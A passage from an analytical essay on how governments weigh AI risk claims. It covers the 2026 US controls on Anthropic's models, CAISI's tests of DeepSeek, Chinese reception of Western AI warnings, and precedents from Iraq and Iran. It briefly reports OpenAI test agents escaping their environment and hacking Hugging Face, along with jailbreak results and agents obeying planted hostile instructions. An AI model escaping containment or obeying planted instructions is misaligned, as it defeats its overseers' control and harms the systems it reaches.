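The government published no written assessment that outsiders could compare with the officials' statements. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that no other department had needed to approve the letter. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily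 strong. Only Anthropic has reported the researchers' opinion, but if its account is right, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Lutnick had found inadequate.

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had helped set up the Pentagon's programme for rewarding people who report software flaws. She told Axios within a day that the order looked "way out of line" with what Amazon had found. Officials then called her a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Calling her that did not address her argument and may have discouraged other reviewers. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the order, but their signatures add little evidence beyond her assessment if most of them had not read the report.

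Some invented figures illustrate how far each statement should move an estimate of the risk. Suppose a foreign government had thought there was a 20% chance that Fable gave attackers help they could not get from other public models. It might guess that Washington would issue such an order in 60% of cases where the danger was real and, given the feud, in 30% of cases where it was not. The order then raises the estimate to 33%. Anthropic would probably deny the danger either way, say in 70% of cases where it was real and 90% where it was not, so its denial lowers the estimate only to 28%. Moussouris's verdict moves the estimate further, even though Anthropic chose her. If she would have reached the same verdict in 30% of cases where the danger was real and 75% where it was not, the estimate falls to 13%.

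### Why the controls came off

On 26 June Lutnick let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refused more harmless requests.

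The quick reversal has two plausible explanations. The danger may have been narrow enough for a filter to fix in two weeks, in which case the filter would probably have been enough without a worldwide shutdown. Or the government may have used the order to win promises about future models. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary testing scheme. On the day the controls came off, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with releasing one to the public the next morning.

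| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Parts of the claim | A bypass exists; it unlocks special abilities; foreign spies may use them; shutting out foreigners helps |
| Source of evidence | One report by Amazon, and perhaps secret intelligence about Chinese access |
| Assessor | CAISI, according to Kessler; no published assessment |
| Interests | The administration was feuding with Anthropic; Anthropic was about to sell shares |
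| Signal | Amazon's warning put its own investment at risk |
| Independent check | One reviewer, whom Anthropic chose |
| What changed afterwards | A new filter and promises to cooperate; controls lifted after 18 days |

*When intelligence becomes a controlled capability*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, calls it "almost impossible to know from the outside" who was right. That was true of the suspected Chinese access but less true of the bypass, since anyone with Amazon's report could have tried the same tasks on the models that were still available. An allied government could also have asked Britain what its AI Security Institute had found when it tested Fable's safeguards before the launch.

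On the night of 12 June, a careful outsider could have concluded that Fable's safeguards had a gap of unknown size and that nobody had reported an attack. By the next evening, when Moussouris's opinion was public, the outsider could also have concluded that the gap probably gave attackers nothing new. Neither the outsider nor Congress could have found out what standard the government was applying. On 18 June, four members of the US House of Representatives (2026), from both parties, asked who had tested the model and whether other models had the same ability. Five members of the US Senate (2026) were still asking for the standards on 3 August.

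### American claims about Chinese models

CAISI also tests foreign models. For its September 2025 report on DeepSeek, it compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. A small OpenAI model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow hostile instructions planted where they would encounter them.

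Lutnick went further and said the report demonstrated "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a claim CAISI had not tested. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, objected that CAISI had found no back door and no data theft. He also pointed out that people who run a downloaded model on their own computers send nothing to China. CAISI had run downloaded copies on its own servers, so its results show little about what DeepSeek's app does with users' data.

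The security findings were easy to check because anyone can download the models. In January 2025 the American company Cisco, working with University of Pennsylvania researchers, tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and all 50 worked. But 96% of them also worked on Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta. DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but this weakness was not unique to Chinese models. Cisco sells AI security products, so it had an interest in finding weak safeguards, though not especially in Chinese models.

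On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. They called this growing use a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and proposed barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

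In 2025 Lutnick argued against Chinese models partly because they were bad. The chairs now praised the models' quality but still argued against them. Both could be right, since the models improved a great deal in between. The chairs' praise deserves some trust because it is awkward for politicians who want American models to win. But a foreign government should notice that opposite findings about quality led to the same advice.

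The praise does not show whether the models are a security risk. The most specific public test is from CrowdStrike, an American security company, which reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of ordinary cases, but in 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than sabotage. Other laboratories can repeat the test on any model they plan to use.

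American restrictions can increase the use of Chinese models. The five senators wrote that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the June suspension. They also described a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in because American models refused to help.

| Question | DeepSeek evaluation, 2025 | House chairs' report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
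| Parts of the claim | DeepSeek lags; it is easy to misuse; relying on it is dangerous | Companies are adopting Chinese models; this is a security risk |
| Source of evidence | CAISI's own tests | Named companies' choices |
| Assessor | CAISI, part of the Commerce Department | Congressional committees |
| Interests | Promoting American AI | Promoting American AI; limiting China |
| Signal | Little; the findings suited the department | The chairs conceded that the models work well |
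| Independent check | Cisco found similar weaknesses, in an American model too | Anyone can test the models |
| What changed afterwards | Chinese models improved and spread | Too early to say |

A careful reader in 2025 could have accepted CAISI's measurements, at least for the versions it tested, and rejected Lutnick's broader conclusion. A government thinking of using a Chinese model could have downloaded it and tested it on the intended task, which was better than relying on either side.

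### China's claim about Nvidia's H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "back doors" in its H20 chip. A back door is a hidden way to control a device or take data from it. The US government had agreed weeks earlier to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again.

The regulator published no test results. It cited a proposal by American lawmakers to make exported chips report their location, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The proposal was real, but it suggests that chips did not already report their location. In August an account linked to China's state broadcaster repeated that the H20 could have a remote shutdown function, again without technical evidence. Nvidia's security chief replied that its chips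 had no back doors, kill switches or spyware.

Nvidia's denial proves little because the company wanted to sell chips, although the later discovery of a back door would ruin its business around the world. Beijing also had interests, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy chips from domestic makers such as Huawei and was negotiating with Washington over trade. Lutnick had also boasted on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

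China's suspicion had some basis. Photographs leaked by Edward Snowden show National Security Agency staff opening Cisco shipments to plant surveillance devices in the equipment. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers with advanced chips, to catch smugglers. But those trackers were in the packaging or the servers, and the report did not indicate that Nvidia had built anything into its chips.

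China could have produced better evidence than Washington usually can. Its companies had been buying H20s since 2024, so its laboratories could take the chips apart and monitor what they sent over a network. Publishing evidence of a back door would not have exposed an agent, and it would have embarrassed Washington in every country that buys American chips. China's silence is therefore fairly strong evidence that it had found nothing. It does not prove that the chip has no back door, because a hidden circuit among tens of billions of transistors is very hard to find.

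| Question | H20 back doors, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Parts of the claim | The chip can report its location; someone can shut it down remotely; Washington would do so |
| Source of evidence | An American bill and unnamed American experts |
| Assessor | China's internet regulator; no published assessment |
| Interests | China wanted to promote its own chips; Nvidia wanted sales |
| Signal | No public order to unplug H20s already in use |
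| Independent check | None published, though Chinese laboratories had the chips |
| What changed afterwards | Regulators discouraged purchases, then pushed foreign AI chips out of new state-funded data centres |

The later restrictions covered every foreign maker's AI chips, and a wish to build up Chinese industry explains that better than a fault in one Nvidia product does. Other governments could not easily test the H20, because Nvidia made it for China, but many had access to the H100, which has the same basic design. A government that owned H100s could have concluded on 31 July that China had not shown that a back door existed, and still have taken the simple precaution of monitoring what its own chips sent out.

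## How China and the Global South have read Western AI warnings

The common view in the West that China dismisses Western AI warnings as an excuse to hold it back is only half right, as an exchange in September 2026 shows. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on leading AI companies to slow down. In the same essay, he warned of "grave danger" to America and other countries if China took the lead in AI, and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that China's Foreign Ministry responded on Monday by condemning "fearmongering".

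On the Sunday in between, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published his own warning. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he named six main risks from AI, including one to the security of China's political regime. *Head of Chinese Intelligence Warns of Risks Linked to AI* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian) adds that Chen pointed to AI's growing ability to find flaws in computer systems and write programs that exploit them. Anthropic had warned of the same thing in April. Chen accepted part of the American warning but rejected the policy that came with it, writing that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to control the technology and monopolize its standards.

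### Officials and state media

China's Foreign Ministry did not deny that AI could be dangerous. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman calling AI "a consequential technology" that all parties should develop openly "for good and for all". Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) reports that China had agreed with the United States in May to cooperate on AI "guardrails".

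Chinese officials seem more worried in private. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cites a Bloomberg report that they feared someone could use Anthropic's Mythos model against China, and resented that Anthropic denied them even ordinary use of it. Officials have less reason to posture when they speak privately. But the report appeared shortly before Xi Jinping was due to meet President Trump, when airing a grievance might have helped China bargain.

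State media have made the containment argument most bluntly. Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) argues that Washington labels every Chinese breakthrough a threat and then tries to suppress it. The column cites the blacklisting of more than 50 Chinese companies but does not examine whether any of the alleged dangers was real.

By September 2026, Global Times was conceding more. Its reporters accept in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that there are "legitimate safety concerns" about AI, but accuse American executives of wanting to preserve their market dominance. As evidence, they point out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power.

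This is a reasonable test of sincerity, but Anthropic's behaviour fits more than one explanation. A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone, because its competitors would overtake it. Amodei's words are better evidence for the containment reading. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that the restrictions would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". He openly wants the policy to hold China back, but that does not show he invented the danger, since he may think a Chinese lead is part of it.

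Chinese state media do not all take the same line. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that the science ministry's newspaper covered the incident in neutral, technical language. The next day, a commentary channel of the state broadcaster published a long attack on Anthropic. Its author demanded a distinction between real safety threats and "merely technological competition", and a scientific definition of safety that both sides could accept. Other governments would also benefit from such a definition. But Beijing had itself blurred that distinction in 2025, when it suggested, without publishing evidence, that Nvidia's H20 chip had back doors.

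### What Chinese readers saw of four Western essays

China's technology press has treated the warnings more sympathetically. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a study by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. The fellow collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years.

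| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through a vast state project | 13 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and others | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
| *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others | The United States and China race towards superintelligence | More than 20 |
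| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei | Powerful AI brings grave risks, and there are ways to defend against them | More than 20 |

The fellow judged that 85% of the sources were neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay. Rivalry between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18%, or about four sources, for Amodei's essay.

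A financial news site translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm replaced the party's name with "large state entities". The originals are freely available in China and some writers did discuss the rivalry, so the fellow thinks editors were probably censoring themselves rather than obeying an order. The editors may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

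The study is good evidence that Chinese readers can easily find these warnings, since coverage of *AI 2027* and coverage of Amodei's essay each probably reached more than a million people. It is weaker evidence that those readers believe the warnings, because a writer who summarizes an argument without comment has not endorsed it. Omissions in the summaries also make the reception look more favorable. Most readers of the summaries never saw what Amodei had written about their government, so they could not object to it. State outlets, which might have objected, hardly covered the essays.

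By September, readers had heard much more about Amodei's views on China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) found commenters on Chinese technology forums calling his warnings alarmist and his company "techno-fascist". Other events had also angered them by then, so the change cannot be attributed to the missing passages alone.

### Accepting the danger and doubting the motive

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, few Chinese commentators doubted it was as good at hacking as the company said. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates several reactions. One security researcher thought Anthropic was right to let large companies fix their software first. A writer on a site for entrepreneurs imagined Anthropic warning the world about hackers and then selling protection to companies that shared its values, because "collecting protection money makes money too".

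China-based analysts at IDC, a consulting firm, complained that Chinese security companies could not use the AI model Mythos to look for software flaws. Chinese banks and hospitals run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found them. The complaint makes sense only if the analysts believed the model was dangerous. They exaggerated the exclusion somewhat, since anyone can download a fix once the maintainers of an open-source program publish it.

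In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), Li Yan, who works at a Beijing think tank with ties to Chinese intelligence, describes models powerful enough to penetrate finance, energy and defence systems. She calls their restricted release "an exclusive AI club" meant to preserve American leadership, and concludes that China must develop such technology independently.

The Chinese writers who believed Anthropic's claims about Mythos had not been able to test the model. They relied on what Anthropic had published, so their belief adds almost nothing to the evidence about what Mythos can do. Some of them also had an interest in believing the claims, because a frightening American model is a good argument for spending more on Chinese ones.

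Yao Xu and Guo Borui make a more careful case about motive in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They examine a June 2026 essay in which Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of the largest models. They accept that testing would help with technical risks, but point out that Anthropic already pays for it, so a law would cost the company little while burdening start-ups and universities. That burden would be smaller than they suggest, because Amodei proposed testing only models above a certain amount of computing power. The burden would be heavier for Chinese companies that build large open models.

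Yao and Guo also ask why Amodei wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons only for "domestic use", when the danger crosses borders. They think he was trying to please the Trump administration. Another explanation is that he was discussing civil liberties, where the worry is that a government will turn such weapons on its own citizens. Still, it is useful to ask of any risk claim whether the proposed rule would also bind the claimant's own side.

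The sharpest dispute over motive has been about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its models on an industrial scale. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that Chinese commentators called this a "thief crying thief", because Anthropic had trained its own models on text taken from the internet without permission. This charge of hypocrisy does not show that Anthropic's accusation was false. In September, after three American security agencies had made similar accusations, China's Commerce Ministry called them groundless but added, more in defence of the practice than in denial, that many AI companies use distillation.

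On the day Anthropic accused Chinese companies, the Pentagon was pressing it to drop its limits on military use of its AI. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) quotes a Chinese academic, Gao Lingyun, who took the dispute as proof that "national security" had become a political tool. A columnist on the Chinese news site Guancha thought instead that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared powerful AI in anyone's hands, since he had refused the American military as well as accusing Chinese companies. The refusal is good evidence of sincerity because it led the government to blacklist Anthropic from federal contracts.

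Staff at Chinese AI companies can share the fear. Zhang describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who expects AI to match his specialist work within about a year. He worries that a few companies will end up controlling most of the world's resources, and says he keeps working because other companies would build the same models anyway. But he trusts Anthropic so little that he compared its control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Zhang thinks Chinese analysts look for commercial or anti-Chinese motives and so underestimate how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs about AI. If she is right, the large number of Chinese analysts who doubt American motives is weaker evidence of insincerity than it appears.

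### China's safety bodies and what they mean by safety

China has its own AI safety institutions, and some of their scientists were worried about AI before most politicians were. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces this concern to a small group in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese researchers later joined a 2023 international statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. In February 2025 several institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan, a government adviser at Tsinghua University.

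As of June 2025 the association mainly represented China abroad. It did not test models itself, but some of its members did, checking, for example, whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues think that the association's experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government supports it largely to gain a voice in international talks. The association cannot delay the release of a Chinese model, so Beijing gives up little by supporting it, and its existence is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

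Rules for Chinese developers would be better evidence. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that a 2024 national safety framework covered the loss of human control over AI, that a 2025 version expanded on this, and that officials are now writing rules to keep users in charge of what AI agents do. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control such risks.

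Critics object that much of what China calls AI safety is political control. In *How China Sees AI Safety*, Colville examines standards that the country's internet regulator issued in March 2025. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. A related set of sample questions classifies efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as undermining national unity. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two named none, and the third mixed some suggestions with praise for government projects.

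The test covered only three chatbots and one question, but the text of the standards supports Colville's point. The standards do not show whether Beijing shares Western fears about AI. The Communist Party would want to control what chatbots say even if AI posed no wider danger, but it could also worry about losing control of a model. A Chinese official who calls for "AI safety" may have any of the 31 risks in mind.

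Censorship also makes Chinese public opinion hard to gauge. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, which Wang cites, 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Wang warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value, because the authorities delete criticism and have silenced a law professor who opposed facial recognition in Beijing's subway. The question is also a poor measure of belief in Western warnings, because someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think a catastrophe is possible.

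### Other priorities in the Global South

Developing countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America, often called the Global South, have mostly raised other problems. Britain called the first big international AI meeting, held in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. India called the one it hosted in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit. One of the Indian summit's seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and another with spreading access to resources such as computing power. India made safety one subject among several, but did not deny that the risks exist.

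China offers these countries the access they want. Xi said at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World AI Cooperation Organization. China gains customers and influence from this offer, so its reassurances about open AI deserve the same scrutiny as American warnings.

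Some guests agreed with their host. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, as saying governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning". He thought countries first needed a chance to take part in the AI economy, and said Mongolia was ready to work with China. He objected to the timing of rules, which leaves open whether he believes the warnings.

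Campaigners from the same countries are much less friendly to Beijing. In July two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, complained in their *Joint statement* (2026) to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while poorer countries supply minerals, energy and badly paid labour. They want public investment in computing power, and AI agreements that follow the climate treaty principle that all countries share responsibility but rich ones must do more. They are asking who owns AI and who benefits from it, and none of their five main demands is about dangerous models, so better evidence that Mythos can break into networks would not answer them.

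The Pakistani essayist who compared American AI policy with Eisenhower's offer of nuclear technology had a third complaint, that Washington only lends such technology. A country can resent this and still fully believe that nuclear weapons are dangerous. But the comparison is relevant to whether a country should accept a restriction, because a promise of continued access to American models is worth less if Washington can end that access at will.

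### How allies reacted to the June suspension

Allies had that experience in June 2026, when Washington's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use an earlier Mythos model to look for weaknesses. Euronews (2026) quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament who had just resigned as armed forces minister, as saying that British hospitals had been piloting a model that "got switched off by a foreign government". It also reports that Geert Wilders, the leader of the Dutch far right, wrote that he wanted Fable back and called for the Netherlands to speed up work on its own models.

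These politicians objected to losing access without warning, and they had their own causes to promote. Carns used the episode to complain about Britain's industrial decline. Their anger shows how much goodwill the restriction lost, but it is hardly evidence about whether Fable's safeguards were adequate. Allied distrust of American security claims also predates AI, as polls in France and Germany after the Iraq invasion showed.

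The more lasting reaction was a wish to depend less on the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) calls the suspension a "wake-up call" and argues that European states must make control of their digital dependencies a priority. Eight days before the order, Li Yan had urged China to rely on itself. By shutting out allies as well as rivals, Washington gave both a reason to build or buy models it could not switch off, even if its warning about Fable was true.

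## Deciding what to accept and what to ask for in return

The allies who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could believe the American warning and still think the shutdown was a mistake. Whether a measure is justified depends not only on how likely the danger is, but also on how much harm the danger would cause, how much of that harm the measure would prevent, and what drawbacks the measure has.

Suppose a restriction would cost a country 2 units, whether or not the danger is real. A real danger would do 100 units of harm, and the restriction would prevent half of it. Accepting makes sense if the probability of the danger, multiplied by 50, comes to more than 2. The threshold is therefore 0.04:

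threshold = cost of the restriction ÷ (harm × share of the harm it prevents)

In the earlier example, the government's belief in the danger was still 0.045 after a neutral expert denied it, so the government should accept the restriction whatever it thinks of its sources. If the harm is only 10, the threshold rises to 0.40, and the decision depends on how far the government trusts the source. It should accept after the neutral expert's warning, which raised belief to 0.79, and narrowly refuse after the interested source's warning, which raised belief to 0.39.

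Two honest governments can agree on the probability of a risk and still have different thresholds for acting on it. A ban on chip exports, for example, may hurt the buyer far more than the seller.

When a government's belief is close to the threshold, its two choices are about equally good, so it loses little by waiting a month for better evidence. Waiting is more dangerous if the harm could come all at once during that month.

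### Inflated stakes

A claimant that cannot make a danger look more likely can instead claim that it would do more harm. In the example, a claimed harm of 10,000 lowers the threshold to four in 10,000, and a claimed harm of a million lowers it to four in a million. Almost no government could be sure that a danger was less likely than that, so nearly all would have to accept whatever the claimant demanded. Someone else could use the same argument for the opposite policy by claiming that a country without its own advanced AI would be at the mercy of others forever.

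Very large harms are possible, so a government should not dismiss a claim just because the stakes sound extreme, but it should ask how likely such harms are. Suppose a real danger usually does 10 units of harm but does 1,000 in one case out of 100. The average harm is then about 20, and the threshold is 0.20. If it did 1,000 units in one case out of ten, the average would be 109 and the threshold about 0.04. The decision therefore depends on how often the extreme harm occurs, which evidence that a model can break into networks does not show. The claimant should explain each step from the model's abilities to the extreme harm, so that others can question it.

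The government also needs evidence that the measure would work. If a restriction prevents only 5% of a harm of 10, the threshold probability is 4. Since no probability can exceed 1, the government should refuse even if it is certain that the danger is real. The order against Fable may have been an example, since Anthropic reported that a Chinese model could do what had alarmed officials. A measure can also make things worse. Washington was right about North Korea's uranium programme in 2002, but after it cut off fuel oil, North Korea went back to making plutonium.

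The people who discovered a danger may know little about whether a restriction would reduce it. Judging that requires knowing who else has the technology, how soon others could build it, and what happened after similar restrictions.

### The six undecided votes of 2003

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain wanted a Security Council resolution clearing the way for war with Iraq. Bulgaria supported them, so they needed five of the six undecided members to reach nine votes. Dawn reported that the six were Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan.

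The six did not defend Iraq. According to UN News, Angola, Chile and Mexico told the Council on 7 March that Iraq was not cooperating enough, and Cameroon and Guinea said that inspections could not continue indefinitely. But all six hoped for a peaceful solution. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, saw no imminent threat and said, "The cost of delay would be much less than the cost of war." He could make this argument without knowing whether Iraq had the weapons. Bulgaria's ambassador replied in effect that delay would do harm too, because Iraq had cooperated only under the threat of the troops on its borders.

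The six had a lot to lose by refusing. The United States was Mexico's largest trading partner, and Chile had just finished negotiating a trade agreement with Washington, as Dawn's *Where SC members stand* noted. The US National Security Agency stepped up its spying on several of the six, according to a leaked memo quoted in The Nation's *Remember When NSA Surveillance Was Used to Help Launch the Iraq War?*

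Such pressure can change a decision without changing anyone's belief. Suppose refusing the restriction would cost 1 unit in lost trade. Accepting then costs only 1 unit more than refusing, so the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.20. If refusing costs 2 units or more, the government does best to accept even if it thinks the danger is imaginary.

The undecided members looked for a way to avoid a simple yes or no. Chile and Mexico drafted a list of seven "achievable" tasks that Iraq would have three weeks to complete, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Delay a Vote on Iraq*. On 14 March Chile's president, Ricardo Lagos, publicly proposed five. He said in remarks broadcast by CNN (2003) that if Iraq failed, it should face the consequences, including force.

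Deseret News' *U.S. quickly rejects Chile's Iraq proposal* reports that Washington rejected Chile's plan within minutes because it did not automatically authorize war if Iraq failed. The Iraq Inquiry (2016) found that a Chilean official had told British diplomats of heavy American pressure, greater than the earlier pressure to support the war resolution. The proposal died the same day. On 17 March the sponsors of the war resolution withdrew it without a vote. It had never attracted more than four supporters, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ*.

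Tony Blair reasonably objected to plans like Chile's. Without an automatic consequence, he told President Chirac of France, Saddam Hussein could have as many last chances as he wanted. A good condition is also one that an innocent party can meet, and one of the five tasks might not have met that standard. It required Iraq to account for 10,000 litres of anthrax. Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in secret and kept few records, so it might have failed this test without having any anthrax left, which could have led Chile to support a war on false grounds.

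A government that sets conditions for its support should be ready to act on the result. Heraldo Muñoz, a Chilean official who later became ambassador to the UN, told the University of Denver Magazine that Chile would have gone along with force if someone had shown that Iraq had the weapons, or if Iraq had been given time to meet strict benchmarks. He admitted that after three more weeks of inspections "the onus would have been on us" to support the Americans.

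### What moved the abstainers on Iran

The IAEA's 35-member board has voted on Iran repeatedly since 2005. Some members were absent or could not vote, so some rows below add up to less than 35.

| Date | For–against–abstaining | What the board did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Found Iran in breach of its obligations |
| February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |
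| November 2009 | 25–3–6 | Criticized Iran for secretly building an enrichment plant |
| November 2011 | 32–2–1 | Expressed concern about possible weapons work |
| November 2022 | 26–2–5 | Demanded urgent answers to the agency's old questions |
| November 2024 | 19–3–12 | Criticized Iran for failing to cooperate |
| June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Found Iran in breach again |
| November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Demanded information about enriched uranium |
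| June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Demanded access to the bombed sites |
| September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council again |

The board's membership changes every year, so a different total does not always mean that any country changed its position. The country lists in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) and *IAEA* (2006) show that five countries moved from abstaining to voting yes: Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen. Iran had restarted enrichment work between the two votes. Russia and China also got a delay in return, because they insisted that the Security Council wait until at least March before acting, according to *Iran reported to U.N. Security Council*.

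India voted yes both times. Dawn's *India pressed to vote against Iran* (2006) reported that the American ambassador had warned that a planned nuclear deal with Washington could die if India did not vote against Iran. Stephen Rademaker, a former American official, later said that India's votes "were coerced", according to the World Socialist Web Site (2007). The Indian defence institute IDSA's *India and the Iranian Nuclear Standoff* defends the 2005 vote on its merits, citing the IAEA's own concern about Iran's compliance. Both accounts could be true, since the IAEA had confirmed that Iran hid nuclear material and India wanted the deal.

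A leaked American cable, the US Mission to the UN in Vienna's *IAEA/Iran* (2009), shows most clearly how governments decided. Turkey did not object to the text of the 2009 resolution but abstained to protect a reactor-fuel deal in which it had a role. Egypt called undeclared nuclear plants a threat to the region, but abstained after failing to get stronger wording on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Pakistan thought the resolution too confrontational. None of these reasons was a doubt about the evidence, so it is misleading to count such votes as second opinions on the danger.

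Members also seem to have cared how much a resolution would do. The 2011 resolution, which had the most support, did not refer Iran to the UN for further action, according to Radio Zamaneh's *IAEA approves resolution regarding Iran*. Russia and China backed that text but have voted against the more recent ones, which probably made a yes vote more awkward for countries friendly to them.

Between June and September 2026, votes for the resolution rose by two and abstentions fell by two. Iran was still refusing to let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Voting yes may also have seemed safe because Russia and China were expected to veto any new sanctions.

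### Terms that make a mistake cheaper

A government that is unsure can offer to accept a measure on terms that limit what it loses if the claim is false.

| Term | What it protects against | Why a claimant may refuse | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the evidence, or a trusted third party's view of it | Forged or misread evidence | It could expose a source or spread a dangerous method | IAEA experts examined the Niger documents in 2003 |
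| An expiry date | A restriction that outlasts its reason | Others may simply wait for it to end | The 2015 Iran deal had end dates for many of its limits |
| Conditions for lifting | New excuses for keeping the restriction | Others may meet the conditions and still cheat | In 1991 the Security Council linked the end of Iraq's oil embargo to disarmament |
| Equal limits on the claimant | A measure meant to keep others behind | It would lose its lead | The 1987 missile treaty bound both the United States and the Soviet Union |
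| A measure that can be reversed | Permanent loss | A temporary concession gives it less security | Iran suspended enrichment in 2004 |

The evidence is easiest to get before the government has agreed to anything. Even then, a small country may not dare to ask. In 2009 the Swiss government wanted to vote on Iran only if wording about sharing member states' information was included, but it dropped the condition after its diplomats in Vienna advised against it. The six undecided members of the Security Council in 2003 had more influence because the Americans needed five of their votes. Countries that depend on American AI models could similarly join together to ask that one laboratory they all trust be allowed to test a model and tell them what it found.

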